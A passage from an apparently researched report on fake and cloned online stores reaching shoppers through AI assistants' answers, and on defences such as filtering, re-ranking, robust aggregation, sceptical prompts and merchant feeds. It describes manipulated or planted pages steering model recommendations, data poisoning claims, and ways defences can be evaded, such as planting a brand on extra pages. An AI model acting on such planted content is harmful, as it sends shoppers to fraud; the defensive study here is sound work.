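Google and OpenAI responded that they continue to improve the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate. Those results would address Podqi's criticism only if the tests checked shop addresses, since an assistant can answer general questions accurately and still pick the wrong website for a small clothing brand.

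### Larger figures in the Black Friday coverage

Some later reports gave a rate twice as high. CBS News published *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) on 26 November. Focal News then repeated its findings and wrote that more than 18% of the answers in Podqi's test drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website".

Judging by their wording, the two figures probably count different things. "Invalid" may include addresses that never worked, which would waste a shopper's time but not risk any money. "Drew on" may include pages that an assistant used as sources but did not suggest as shops. The 9% figure is better to use because it comes with a description of what Podqi counted and how the sites appeared in the answers.

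An earlier test shows how much invalid addresses can add to the count of bad links. In 2025 Netcraft asked models based on GPT-4.1 for the login pages of 50 major brands. The models suggested 131 addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025). Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbots Frequently Get Login URLs Wrong, Netcraft Warns* reports that 34% were inactive, unrelated or potentially dangerous. Some of these domains had no owner or no content, and others belonged to legitimate but unrelated businesses.

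Netcraft found a much lower rate when it counted only malicious links. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Of 2,905 responses, 1.7% contained a malicious link. That is about a fifth of Podqi's overall rate, though Netcraft asked only about large brands' login pages. Netcraft sells protection against such sites, so it has no commercial reason to understate the figure.

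The Black Friday coverage also included a count by Spokeo, a company that sells searches of personal data. As of 15 November, Spokeo had identified 65 online stores imitating 60 brands, including UGG, L.L. Bean and Converse. It did not test any assistant. Nebty's DoppelCart cluster contains almost 119,000 domains, so Spokeo's count is better treated as a set of examples than as an estimate of how many copies exist.

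Spokeo's co-founder, Harrison Tang, told CBS that platforms try not to direct users to fake stores but struggle to keep up with the number of new ones. His explanation is plausible, and it would apply to search engines as well as assistants.

### Cloned stores in ChatGPT's answers

The British scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT returned products, prices and links to sources, and some of the links led to copies of the retailer's website, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. Ask Silver also found copies of the website of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer. The Guardian published the findings on 7 June 2026, and many other outlets repeated them.

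TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection enforcement in England and Wales, listed five of the domains, four imitating the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley and one imitating Dunelm. One of the four added "london" to the retailer's name, and the Dunelm copy inserted a letter.

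Russell & Bromley was an unusually easy target. It went into administration in January 2026 and became part of the clothing retailer Next, so it no longer had its own website. People kept searching for the brand, and the copies had no official site to outrank. This doesn't explain the Dunelm copies, because Dunelm still sells through its own website.

The finding shows that ChatGPT linked to cloned stores, but not how often. The reports don't state how many questions Ask Silver asked or how many answers included no fake stores.

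Ask Silver offers the public a free scam checker, and publicity about scams brings it users. National Trading Standards issued the warning jointly with Ask Silver, and its Friends Against Scams campaign uses the company's technology (Friends Against Scams, *Ask Silver*), so it is not a fully independent second source.

OpenAI removed the reported sites from ChatGPT's search index, according to *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026). Dunelm told customers to shop only through its official website or app and said it acts to remove fraudulent sites.

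### Poisoning or ordinary search spam

Anna Jones of Ask Silver told The Guardian that the model behind ChatGPT might have been "poisoned", meaning that someone had put misleading content into the data it relies on. Others repeated this suspicion more firmly. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* attributes it to "researchers", and National Trading Standards put "poisoned AI models" in the title of its announcement.

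The announcement's notes cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues that used gibberish triggers. The experiment did not involve shop addresses and provides no evidence about what happened in ChatGPT.

"Poisoning" implies both that the fake stores entered through training and that their operators were targeting AI systems, and each claim needs its own evidence.

#### The route

The available evidence suggests that ChatGPT found the cloned stores through retrieval rather than learning about them in training. Its answer linked to the stores as sources, and OpenAI responded by changing the search index, which does not affect what a model learned in training. The timing also fits, since only five months passed between Russell & Bromley's collapse and Ask Silver's report. That is a short time for a model to be trained on new pages, although some of the copies may be older than the collapse.

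Researchers could test whether a cloned store's address came from the model's training data or from web search by asking the same model for Russell & Bromley bags with search switched off. If the model still gave the address, it probably came from the training data, though the model could also have generated an address that fraudsters happened to own. If the address appeared only with search switched on, it came from the search results. Nobody has reported running this test on the Russell & Bromley copies.

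#### The intent

Showing that a cloned store came through retrieval doesn't reveal whom its operator meant to deceive. Fraudsters were making fake stores rank in search engines long before assistants began to use the same results. These are some of the signs that would help to separate the two cases:

| Evidence | Ordinary search spam | Pages aimed at assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The store also ranks for the same query in an ordinary search engine | The store appears in AI answers but hardly at all in ordinary search |
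| Versions of the page | People and AI crawlers receive the same text | AI crawlers receive different text, or the page hides text from people |
| Writing | Product names, prices and discounts | Passages that repeat shoppers' questions and answer them with the store's name |
| Supporting posts | Few or none | Posts calling the store genuine on sites that assistants often cite |
| Operators' records | Orders for search ranking services | Orders for GEO services, or tests of the store's position in AI answers |

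None of these signs is conclusive by itself. For example, an honest shop may also write its pages around shoppers' questions, and an assistant's search index may differ from Google's for innocent reasons.

The public evidence about the Russell & Bromley copies is consistent with ordinary search spam. Their lookalike addresses and 80% discounts would also work on shoppers arriving from Google. The operators may still have targeted AI assistants deliberately. ThaiCERT wrote in 2025 that attackers had already used content optimised for AI to promote malicious domains, and the sellers behind the Apollo-9 demonstration openly advertised such a service. However, neither example is evidence that these particular stores targeted assistants.

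Norton, which sells security software, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the poisoning theory. In *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* (Stark, 2026), Jakub Kroustek of Gen Threat Labs, the research group of Norton's parent company, said that chatbots aren't built to spot scams: "Nobody has to trick the chatbot, it recommends the site on its own." A ghost store is a fake online shop that poses as a real business to attract buyers.

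Norton also reported a 54% increase in malicious content served to chatbots, and said that both ChatGPT and Claude were at risk. Stark gives no starting number, so we can't convert the increase to a rate. The problem Norton describes includes phishing pages, investment scams and fake download sites as well as fake shops. The company had already warned about chatbots and bogus sites before the previous year's holiday season (Captain, 2025, *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns*).

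### Comparison with ordinary search

Whether assistants have made the problem worse depends on how often a normal search engine shows the same sites, and there appears to be no published measurement of this. Podqi's percentages for three assistants and Ask Silver's example both lack a matching figure for Google or Bing.

Stark argues that search is "almost always somewhat immune" because a fake site has to compete with the real one and usually loses, whereas an assistant may accept a site based on its content alone. The argument about search is reasonable for a large brand with a working website, but weaker for a brand like Russell & Bromley, whose website is gone, or a small shop that ranks poorly even under its own name.

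Stark also tried to repeat Norton's example. The same question did not produce the fake shop Norton had found, but repeated attempts turned up at least one shop that looked like a ghost store and at least one that the chatbot seemed to have made up. Similar Google searches mostly did not show the same pages, although a search without a location at first returned at least one of them. This is the only direct comparison between a chatbot and Google in these reports. It slightly favours Google, but it involved only a few searches by one journalist.

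The comparison leaves out search advertisements. A search engine could keep fake stores out of its ordinary results and still send many shoppers to them through ads. When the journalist Meghan McCarty Carino (2026) searched Google for the Italian hair care brand Davines, the top sponsored link led to what was probably a fake store. Search ads were also a major source of visitors to the fraudulent shops in Bitaab and colleagues' data.

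A fair comparison would put the same questions about the same brands to assistants and search engines, on the same day and from the same country. The people classifying the sites should not know which system produced each link. Advertisements would need to be counted separately.

The researchers would also have to choose whether to count by response or by link. Netcraft's 2,905 responses contained 20,706 links, about seven each. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of responses but made up 0.24% of all links, if each affected response had only one. A search page with ten results has more chances to include a fake than an answer with three links, so counting by page would make the search engine look worse than counting by link would.

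An assistant often recommends a fake store that a search engine would only list, so equal rates would not mean equal harm. Podqi's 57% is therefore as important to the comparison as its 9%. Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, told The Verge that shoppers should verify a site before entering personal or card details. Landymore adds that people tend to trust chatbots uncritically, but neither Podqi nor Ask Silver measured how shoppers responded to the links.

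### Evidence of losses

None of these tests measured money lost. Podqi collected answers without buying anything, and its data does not show how many people clicked on similar links. Android Authority writes that people who ordered from the cloned stores lost money, but it does not name any victims or say how much they lost.

In *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, the technology journalist Caswell (2026) reports that she got scammed while shopping for a bathing suit. This is the closest thing to a case with a named victim, but one purchase can't show how common such losses are. The best-documented loss from a fraudulent address in a chatbot's answer is still that of the ChatGPT user who was asking for cryptocurrency code rather than shopping.

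An estimate of losses would need several rates that nobody has published together:

losses = shopping questions × *P*(fake store recommended) × *P*(click) × *P*(payment) × average loss after refunds

Podqi's test gives a rough value of 5% for the second term, but only for its own questions and broad definition of a risky site. The other terms could be small, because a shopper may already know the real address, notice an implausible discount, or get the money back from the bank.

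The British banks' total for purchase scams does not show how often assistants send shoppers to fake stores, because it counts scams regardless of how the victim found the seller. Banks could identify the cases involving assistants by asking victims whether one had supplied the link. Assistants' operators could count clicks on links that they later removed as fraudulent, including clicks made before anyone reported the site.

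## Filtering, re-ranking and sceptical instructions

Developers can try to stop fabricated commerce in the training corpus, in the retrieved pages or in the answer. A defence that removes fakes usually removes some honest sellers too, and many defences work only if most of the retrieved pages are genuine.

### Cleaning the training corpus

Three methods could reduce fabricated commerce in a corpus. Source-level filtering drops whole domains, such as those on lists of known fraudulent shops. Deduplication removes near-identical text. Down-weighting reduces the amount of training text in a particular format, such as product pages.

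Source-level filtering has one advantage in training that it lacks in live search, because months or years can pass between a crawl and the training that uses it. By then, people will have reported many of the fake shops in the crawl, and a developer can filter it with a list that security companies compiled afterwards. However, if the list includes an honest shop by mistake, the shop's own pages stay out of the model for as long as the model is in service. A domain list also works poorly against astroturfing, because it can't remove a planted comment without removing the page around it.

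Deduplication had no effect on planted comments in Graf and colleagues' test. It may keep a cloned store instead of the original, and it can remove the pages of honest resellers who all use the manufacturer's description.

Down-weighting has the clearest measured cost, since the quality filters that Wettig and colleagues examined removed about 95% of product-page text, honest or not.

Filtering, re-ranking and sceptical instructions are only proposals for dealing with fake shops. Graf and colleagues measured planted comments, and Wettig and colleagues measured page formats without separating genuine shops from fake ones.

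### Dropping user-generated content

The simplest defence in retrieval is to leave out user-generated content (UGC). Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech compared the reports that the research agent Co-STORM wrote on their 176 questions with and without access to eight UGC sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages. It retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports contained 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. The average quality score, which a language model assigned on a five-point scale, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers warn that this score depends mostly on how well the underlying model writes, so it may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience from forum posts.

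The block stops every comment planted on the eight sites, but it works only if operators don't publish elsewhere. The Apollo-9 articles appeared on Chinese self-publishing platforms, which this list would not have covered. The block also hurts honest businesses that people discuss mainly on forums. A small restaurant whose only independent mentions are in a local Reddit thread would lose all of them.

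### Screening individual pages

A narrower defence checks each page and removes only the suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a language model judge retrieved snippets would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls an agent makes if it judged only user-generated content, and 33% to 61% if it judged every page. The estimate does not cover how many planted comments the model would catch.

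The team tested three statistical detectors on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary snippets of the same length. The detectors measure how predictable a text is, and filters based on them normally remove garbled, unpredictable passages. The planted snippets were more predictable than the ordinary ones, so such a filter would tend to discard ordinary snippets and keep planted ones. Reversing the rule would help little, because the two groups overlapped heavily. The detectors scored between 0.615 and 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

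#### Looking for persuasion

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, use a language model to judge whether a seller's text is trying to win an argument. The model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads step by step to a purchase. If *m* is the highest of the five scores, the overall score *S* is:

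*S* = max(weighted average of the five scores, *b*(*m*))

*b*(*m*) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65) if *m* is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise

The system moves a listing to the bottom of the ranking if *S* reaches 0.55. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so a single device scored at 0.8 is enough to demote a listing (*S* = 0.59), but one scored at 0.7 is not (*S* = 0.53). The system records which device triggered the flag, so an honest seller can appeal against a specific finding.

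The researchers tested it on Amazon listings and web passages, with one manipulated text among ten candidates. The system detected 89.6% of the attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. They also compared it, on a smaller set of Amazon listings, with two defences that alter every listing:

| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest items pushed out of the top three |
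|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cut every description to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

The system misses most text that does not make an argument. It caught only 0.8% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, and 2% to 3% of rewrites that added a confident tone or made-up statistics. It is also designed not to check whether a claim is true, so a fake shop with a plain, factual-sounding description would probably pass.

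The detection rates may also be too high because the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks and judged them, though a stronger model from the same family made the same decision on 98.9% of a sample. Yu and colleagues report that the system is already in use at TopCited.ai, which their paper lists among its authors' affiliations. In a large catalogue, a 1.2% error rate would still produce many false flags, since honest listings far outnumber manipulated ones.

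### Re-ranking the retrieved pages

Re-ranking keeps all the pages but changes their order, which matters because the page listed first influences models far more than the others. Luo and Chen tested a simple version in FORGE, with three of the ten pages altered. They put editorial pages first, commercial pages next and user-generated content last, and kept the search engine's order within each group.

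Re-ranking lowered the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% across 1,350 cases with six downloadable models. All six models improved, but only three by a statistically significant amount. Ministral had the largest drop, at 16.9 percentage points. Re-ranking turned 219 fooled cases into resisted ones and 106 resisted cases into fooled ones, a net reduction of about 17% in fake recommendations.

The new failures occur because FORGE alters the three highest-ranked pages, whatever kind of site they are on. The UGC shares for those ranks add up to an average of only about one UGC page in the three, so re-ranking can move an altered editorial page to first place. Re-ranking might work better against an operator who can publish only on forums, but Luo and Chen did not test that case.

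The method assumes that false content is mostly on sites with user-generated content, but doesn't require a particular number of honest pages. It also depends on a hand-made list of 63 domains and treats every other domain as commercial, so an unknown fake shop's website would rank above a genuine customer's Reddit post.

Re-ranking discards no genuine recommendation, unlike a filter on the finished answer. It can still put small sellers at a disadvantage, because a business that people mention only on forums moves down with the forum pages. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes a related method, RAGRank, which adds a measure of the source's authority to the retrieval score. This method has a similar risk, because a new shop is likely to have little authority.

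#### Training a re-ranker

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, achieved a much larger reduction on a different problem. Their system, GEO Defender, looks for pages that someone has rewritten to appeal to AI search while keeping the facts the same. Each training example contains an original page *d*⁺, a rewritten version *d*ᵃ and another relevant page *d*ᵇ. The re-ranker learns two preferences:

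*d*⁺ ≻ *d*ᵃ and *d*ᵇ ≻ *d*ᵃ

Here ≻ means "should rank above". The second preference discourages the re-ranker from memorising differences between particular pairs of pages. GEO Defender also gives the answering model written advice on using sources. Another language model compiles this advice from earlier successes and failures.

The test set had one rewritten page among ten candidates. Across five models, the defence reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.3% to 6.2%. It also raised the use of other pages from 87.8% to 94.1% of the level in a test with no rewritten page.

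The re-ranker provides most of the benefit without the written advice. On GPT-5.5, the re-ranker alone cut the rate from 45.5% to 10.1% and kept use of other pages at 98.8%. The advice alone cut the rate about as much, to 10.4%, but use of other pages fell to 78.0%.

These figures leave out possible harm to honest sellers. A small manufacturer that adds clear specifications and citations to its website is doing honest generative engine optimisation, but the re-ranker might demote its page for those additions. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ only in intent. Their measure of lost evidence counts only pages that nobody had rewritten, so it misses such cases. The assumption that one page in ten is rewritten also becomes less realistic as more businesses optimise for AI search.

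### Finding a consistent majority

Robust aggregation combines the retrieved pages so that a few false ones cannot determine the answer. RobustRAG, an early method, gets a separate answer from each page and then combines the answers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that RobustRAG guarantees an accurate answer if the number of malicious pages stays below a limit. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes two drawbacks of RobustRAG: it needs a lot of computation, and its outputs are hard to combine.

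Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, developed a version for web search:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. Software finds the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another. If there is a tie, it chooses the set with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

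The guarantee depends on how many pages are corrupt. Suppose the search returns *k* pages, of which *k*′ are corrupt. If *k*′ ≤ *k*/5 and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance of selecting any corrupt page approaches zero as *k* grows. With a perfect checker, the method works whenever *k*′ < *k*/2. For ten pages, the limits are two corrupt pages with an imperfect checker and four with a perfect one.

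The researchers tested the method on factual questions and biographies. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on one set of factual questions when an attacker plants instructions in one of ten pages.

| Method | No attack | First page attacked | Tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

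ReliabilityRAG recovered most of the lost accuracy and cost almost nothing when there was no attack. False statements without instructions gave similar results.

#### Why shopping is harder

Factual questions usually have one correct answer that honest pages tend to share, unlike questions about the best product. In FORGE, sets of ten unaltered pages featured an average of 6.8 different leading brands for phones and PCs and 9.5 for skincare.

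Suppose seven honest skincare pages each favour a different brand, while three altered pages all favour the same fake. If the checker treats different favourites as contradictions, the largest consistent set is the three altered pages, and the defence selects the fake. If the checker treats them as compatible, it removes nothing. This example is an inference from how the method works, as Shen and colleagues did not test product recommendations. Three altered pages out of ten also exceed the one-fifth limit.

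Other methods look for signs that pages have a common origin. *RAGSentinel* describes TrustRAG, which groups pages with similar text to find planted ones, then compares the remaining pages with the model's own knowledge. In shopping, the first step could flag honest resellers who reuse a manufacturer's description, and the second would fail for a new brand because the model would have no knowledge of it to compare with the pages.

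### Filtering the answer

Luo and Chen also tested two filters that remove brands from a finished answer. The first keeps a brand only if the same model names it when asked the question without any web pages. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases but discarded 62% to 79% of genuine recommendations, depending on the model. By design, it excludes every company that opened after the model's training data ended.

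The other filter keeps a brand only if it appears on enough of the ten retrieved pages. The table shows averages across all twelve models.

| Pages required | Fakes removed | Genuine recommendations discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

At the four-page threshold, the filter discarded 52% to 73% of genuine brands. Its 90% success rate depends on the researchers having altered exactly three pages. An operator who planted the brand on a fourth page could pass the filter, and raising the threshold to five would discard even more genuine brands.

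Looking for unusual answers does not work either. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.86, where 1 means identical in meaning. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72. A planted recommendation changes only one or two sentences of a report.

### Why sceptical instructions gave opposite results

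Telling the model to be sceptical is the simplest defence, but two experiments produced conflicting results. In FORGE, such an instruction raised the average fooled rate by 10.5 points. In Fractl's experiment, it cut recommendations of the invented company to 0–4% of runs for eight of the nine models.

The tests differed in several ways:

| | Luo and Chen | Fractl |
|---|---|---|
| What the instruction tells the model | Downgrade or exclude unfamiliar brands without support from several independent sources | Recommend only providers it is confident exist |
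| False pages | Three of ten, in the top three places | One of six |
| Places in the answer | Five | Up to eight |
| Language | Chinese | English |
| Subjects | 225 products and local services | Two kinds of software |

The harm in FORGE was concentrated in the six closed commercial models, whose fooled rate rose by an average of 24 points. The rate rose from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 13% to 44% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 21% to 51% for GPT-5.4. It rose by only 2 or 3 points for the other two, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the six downloadable models, it fell by an average of 3 points.

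Differences between the models probably don't explain the whole conflict. Both experiments included models from DeepSeek and GLM, though perhaps different versions. The instruction changed these models' rates by about one point in FORGE, but cut them from at least 94% to at most 4% in Fractl's test. Language may matter, but Luo and Chen tried the instruction only in Chinese, so their results can't show how much.

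#### A possible explanation

Asking a model for corroboration may favour a fake that appears on three pages, because the model may count them as independent sources. Many genuine brands had less support than that. The three-page filter discarded 49% of genuine recommendations because the brands appeared on fewer than three of the ten pages.

Fractl's instruction is to check whether the company exists. The model can do this using its brand knowledge, which does not include an invented company. There was also only one false page, so no other page appeared to corroborate it.

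This explanation is an inference, but two other experiments are consistent with it. Li and colleagues tested a general warning about manipulated sources in a setting where one page in ten had been rewritten. With the warning, the share of answers using that page fell slightly, from 50.3% to 47.0%, and did not rise for any of the five models. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models in a setting where one seller's page was misleading. Telling the models to require clear support for important claims reduced recommendations of that seller's flawed product by 2.8 to 15.1 points. The comparison with FORGE is only partial because neither experiment involved an invented brand. Li and colleagues rewrote ordinary web pages while keeping their facts, and Wen, Liu and colleagues promoted unsuitable products.

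Luo and Chen suggest instead that the instruction makes a model consider the fake brand when it would otherwise have ignored it. That could also explain why the largest increase, 32 points, was for phones and PCs, where models normally resist fakes well. But if any sceptical instruction had this effect, Fractl's should have backfired too. Neither explanation accounts for why o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed.

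Researchers could settle the question by testing both instructions on the same models, with one false page and with three. If corroboration is the cause, Luo and Chen's wording should backfire only with three pages. If Fractl's wording also fails with three, the number of pages matters more than the wording.

#### The cost of scepticism

The newest models followed Fractl's instruction with little harm to real small companies, which they still recommended in 96% to 100% of runs. Mid-tier models became more reluctant to recommend these companies. Only gpt-oss-120b largely ignored the instruction, and it still recommended the fake in 78% of runs.

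The general warning in Li and colleagues' test had a greater downside with GPT-5.5, whose use of honest pages fell from 89.7% to 71.7% of its level in the test with no rewritten page. Part of the warning's apparent protection came from the model using fewer sources of any kind.

### Checking claims and sellers before recommending

Wen and colleagues got better results by telling the model to check specific claims before ranking products. They used 600 shopping questions about products such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each question, they chose a product that poorly matched the shopper's needs and wrote a misleading seller's page for it. The other sources were truthful.

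The table shows how often the poorly matched product appeared in the top three.

| Model | Truthful seller's page | Misleading page | Misleading page and general caution | Misleading page and claim check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 64.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 67.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 88.2% | 73.2% |

In the claim check, the model lists the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. For example, it might record that the seller says a feature comes with the cheapest plan but the pricing page contradicts this. Asking only for reasons and citations was less reliable and made two of the three models more likely to recommend the unsuitable product.

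With the check, the share of answers with a best-matching product in the top three rose by 1.6 points for Gemma and 8.8 for Qwen but fell by 4.5 for Devstral, so the check did not make the models' recommendations less suitable in general.

The method relies on the other sources being truthful and containing the contradicting facts. This assumption is reasonable for a known product with published specifications, but an invented brand may have no page that contradicts it, because nobody else has written about it.

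An agent can look for more evidence instead of relying on the pages it already has. *ShieldRAG* (2026) checks several candidate answers against newly retrieved documents, excluding those that produced the candidates. This prevents a planted page from being used to confirm its own claims, but the new documents may also be false, as with the planted pages about the invented paperweight maker Xarumei.

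*Batch-of-Thought* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks sellers for an e-commerce company. The model receives the shop's name, company name, email domain, product categories and a sample product, and judges whether the seller is fraudulent. If the name seems generic, suspicious or unfamiliar, the model searches for it. It also checks whether the sample product makes sense for that shop.

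A shopping assistant could run the same check before showing a link. The instructions set no limit on how many search results may be corrupt, but the check is useful only if the pages about the seller are mostly honest. The operator of a new fake shop may have written every page about it, and there may be no pages about a new honest shop.

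## Checking sellers and reviews at the source

If one operator may have written every page about a shop, an assistant needs evidence from outside those pages. Shop software companies, payment companies and review platforms deal directly with sellers and customers, so they have records that no web page can supply. Several governments also require some of these companies to check who is selling and who is reviewing.

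### How product feeds admit sellers

Sellers can use a product feed to send their catalogues to an assistant without a crawler or a search ranking. As of December 2026, Shopify, OpenAI and Google run the main programmes.

#### Shopify

Shopify Catalog is a searchable database of products from stores that use Shopify's software. An AI assistant can search it for something like "organic cotton sweater" and receive matching products with prices, stock levels and shop links. Shopify lets any AI agent read the Catalog, and the largest services that use it include ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Shopify adds eligible products automatically. Merchants can block individual AI channels but cannot leave the Catalog itself.

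The requirements can include a supported market, compliance with product rules, a price above zero, and other "quality or safety requirements". Shopify then sorts each product into a standard category and infers missing details, such as material or age group, from the merchant's own titles, descriptions and pictures. If a seller describes resin as amethyst, the standardized record may therefore repeat the false claim.

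Shopify has set stricter conditions for its own shopping app, Shop. A 2024 version of Shopify's *Requirements for displaying your store in Shop* requires a store to use Shopify's payment service and keep its chargeback rate below 1% over six months. A chargeback is a payment that a bank reverses after a customer disputes it. Sellers cannot lower this rate by publishing more pages, so it is a better signal than anything on a website. Taken literally, though, the limit would exclude an honest shop with 80 orders after a single chargeback, because one in 80 is 1.25%.

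#### OpenAI

Only approved partners can send product feeds directly to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Get Started*. OpenAI prohibits, among other things, products that involve deceptive practices, and it makes merchants responsible for following its rules. It may remove a product or ban a seller that breaks them.

OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* advises merchants that including reviews and "performance signals" in their feeds improves ranking and user trust. A direct feed identifies who supplied the information, but OpenAI does not verify reviews, so a seller can still submit only flattering ones or invent them.

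OpenAI's Instant Checkout let shoppers buy without leaving ChatGPT, but the company found the first version too inflexible. Merchants now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrates on helping people find products, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Shoppers therefore have to trust the merchant's website again when they pay, which is when a cloned store can defraud them.

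#### Google

Google's Merchant Center holds the product data that sellers upload for advertisements and free listings. Its rules set out the most explicit check of the three programmes. A 2024 version of Google's *Misrepresentation* policy prohibits false identities, impersonation of other brands, and fictitious businesses that cannot supply what they advertise. Google compares a seller's product data, website and accounts with third-party sources, and suspends serious offenders without warning.

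Google is also introducing a checkout inside its Gemini assistant and AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. The checkout uses the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard Google developed with Shopify. Google offers it only to selected merchants, who must apply through a form. The testing tools in Merchant Center are visible only to pilot merchants in the United States, according to Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center*.

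#### The open web remains

None of these programmes prevents a fake shop from appearing as a link in an ordinary answer, even if the shop could never join a feed. OpenAI combines feed data with "other third-party content" when it selects products. Its shopping research mode reads public retail sites directly, though OpenAI offers merchants an allowlisting process to make sure their sites are available to it.

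Podqi's September 2026 test, which Landymore describes, found risky stores in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini while these programmes were already running. The published results do not show which links came from feeds and which came from the web. That breakdown would be the most direct evidence of whether merchant checks work, but no one appears to have published it.

An assistant could read the open web for opinions but show purchase links only for sellers that a company has checked. This would stop most links to cloned stores, but it would also exclude honest shops that don't belong to a seller-checking programme.

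### Whether feeds favour large and paying sellers

Feeds let a few companies decide which sellers an assistant can find, and those companies also earn money from sellers. The retailers OpenAI named as feed partners in March 2026 were all large: Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair.

Smaller sellers who reach AI channels through Shopify depend on its terms. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, dated July 2026, let the company decide at its sole discretion who is eligible and end the service without notice. Shopify may charge a fee on sales through some AI channels, on top of its usual subscription and transaction fees. It accepts no liability for what the channels do.

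Payment can also affect which products appear. According to Shopify's *About Catalogs*, approved developers can request "promoted placements", paid positions in the Catalog's search results, and earn commission on the sales. This gives the developer of a shopping agent a financial reason to favour some products.

OpenAI says that product results in ChatGPT are not advertisements. An earlier version of its help page also said the results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships", but the later version omits those words. Sellers can no longer cite that assurance, though its removal does not show that partnerships now affect the results.

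#### A shop that disappeared from the feed

Garamoto, a small American motorcycle parts shop with about 21,000 products, almost stopped receiving visits from ChatGPT on 25 July, according to its representative's post on Shopify's developer forum, *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog (search + lookup verified)* (2026). ChatGPT had been sending the shop between 3 and 11 visits a day, and three orders in July came through the shopping feed.

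The shop's products were still in Shopify Catalog a month later. A search there for one tyre listed Garamoto fourth out of 20. The same search in ChatGPT's shopping results returned ten merchants but not Garamoto, whose price of $133.99 would have been the second lowest.

Shopify's support staff said the products were being sent to ChatGPT and suggested asking OpenAI. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* refers merchants to Shopify's help pages and states that OpenAI's support team cannot manage their catalogues. Garamoto suspected a change in OpenAI's feed format a few days before the visits stopped. This is one seller's account, and a technical fault would explain the loss of visits at least as well as deliberate exclusion would.

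*Merchant products no longer appearing in Shopify Catalog API* describes a similar case, from an agency working for a French shop. All of the shop's products disappeared from Catalog searches although nobody had changed its settings, and the agency could find no documentation of the eligibility criteria.

Google's stricter checks also burden honest sellers. A specialist writing for Search Engine Land says the Merchant Center suspensions they see most often involve the misrepresentation policy, and calls Google's explanations vague. To be reinstated, sellers usually have to fix several parts of their website and product feed before appealing.

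#### The case for feeds

Shopify's automatic inclusion of shops in its Catalog is the best answer to the objection. A small shop doesn't have to apply, prepare a separate feed or know anything about GEO. Brands that use other software can join through Shopify's Agentic plan, according to The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms*.

A feed may be the easiest way for a shop that ranks poorly in search to reach an assistant. The former Shopify employee who found hundreds of thousands of active shops missing from Common Crawl, writing as dneufeld, argues that such shops are also the least able to rely on a famous name. Feeds can supply their current prices and products but do little to improve models' knowledge of their brands, because Shopify prohibits developers from training models on Catalog results without its consent or the merchant's.

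The open web also works as a backup to product feeds. On 24 August, Garamoto received another order from ChatGPT, this time through a plain link in a web answer. The shop would not have received that order from an assistant that accepted only products from feeds.

Feeds therefore do fairly well at letting small sellers in, but worse when something goes wrong. Garamoto got no explanation and had nobody to appeal to. A published reason for each exclusion and a working appeal would help honest sellers more than looser checks, though detailed reasons would also help fraudsters correct their mistakes.

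### Verified purchases and other review checks

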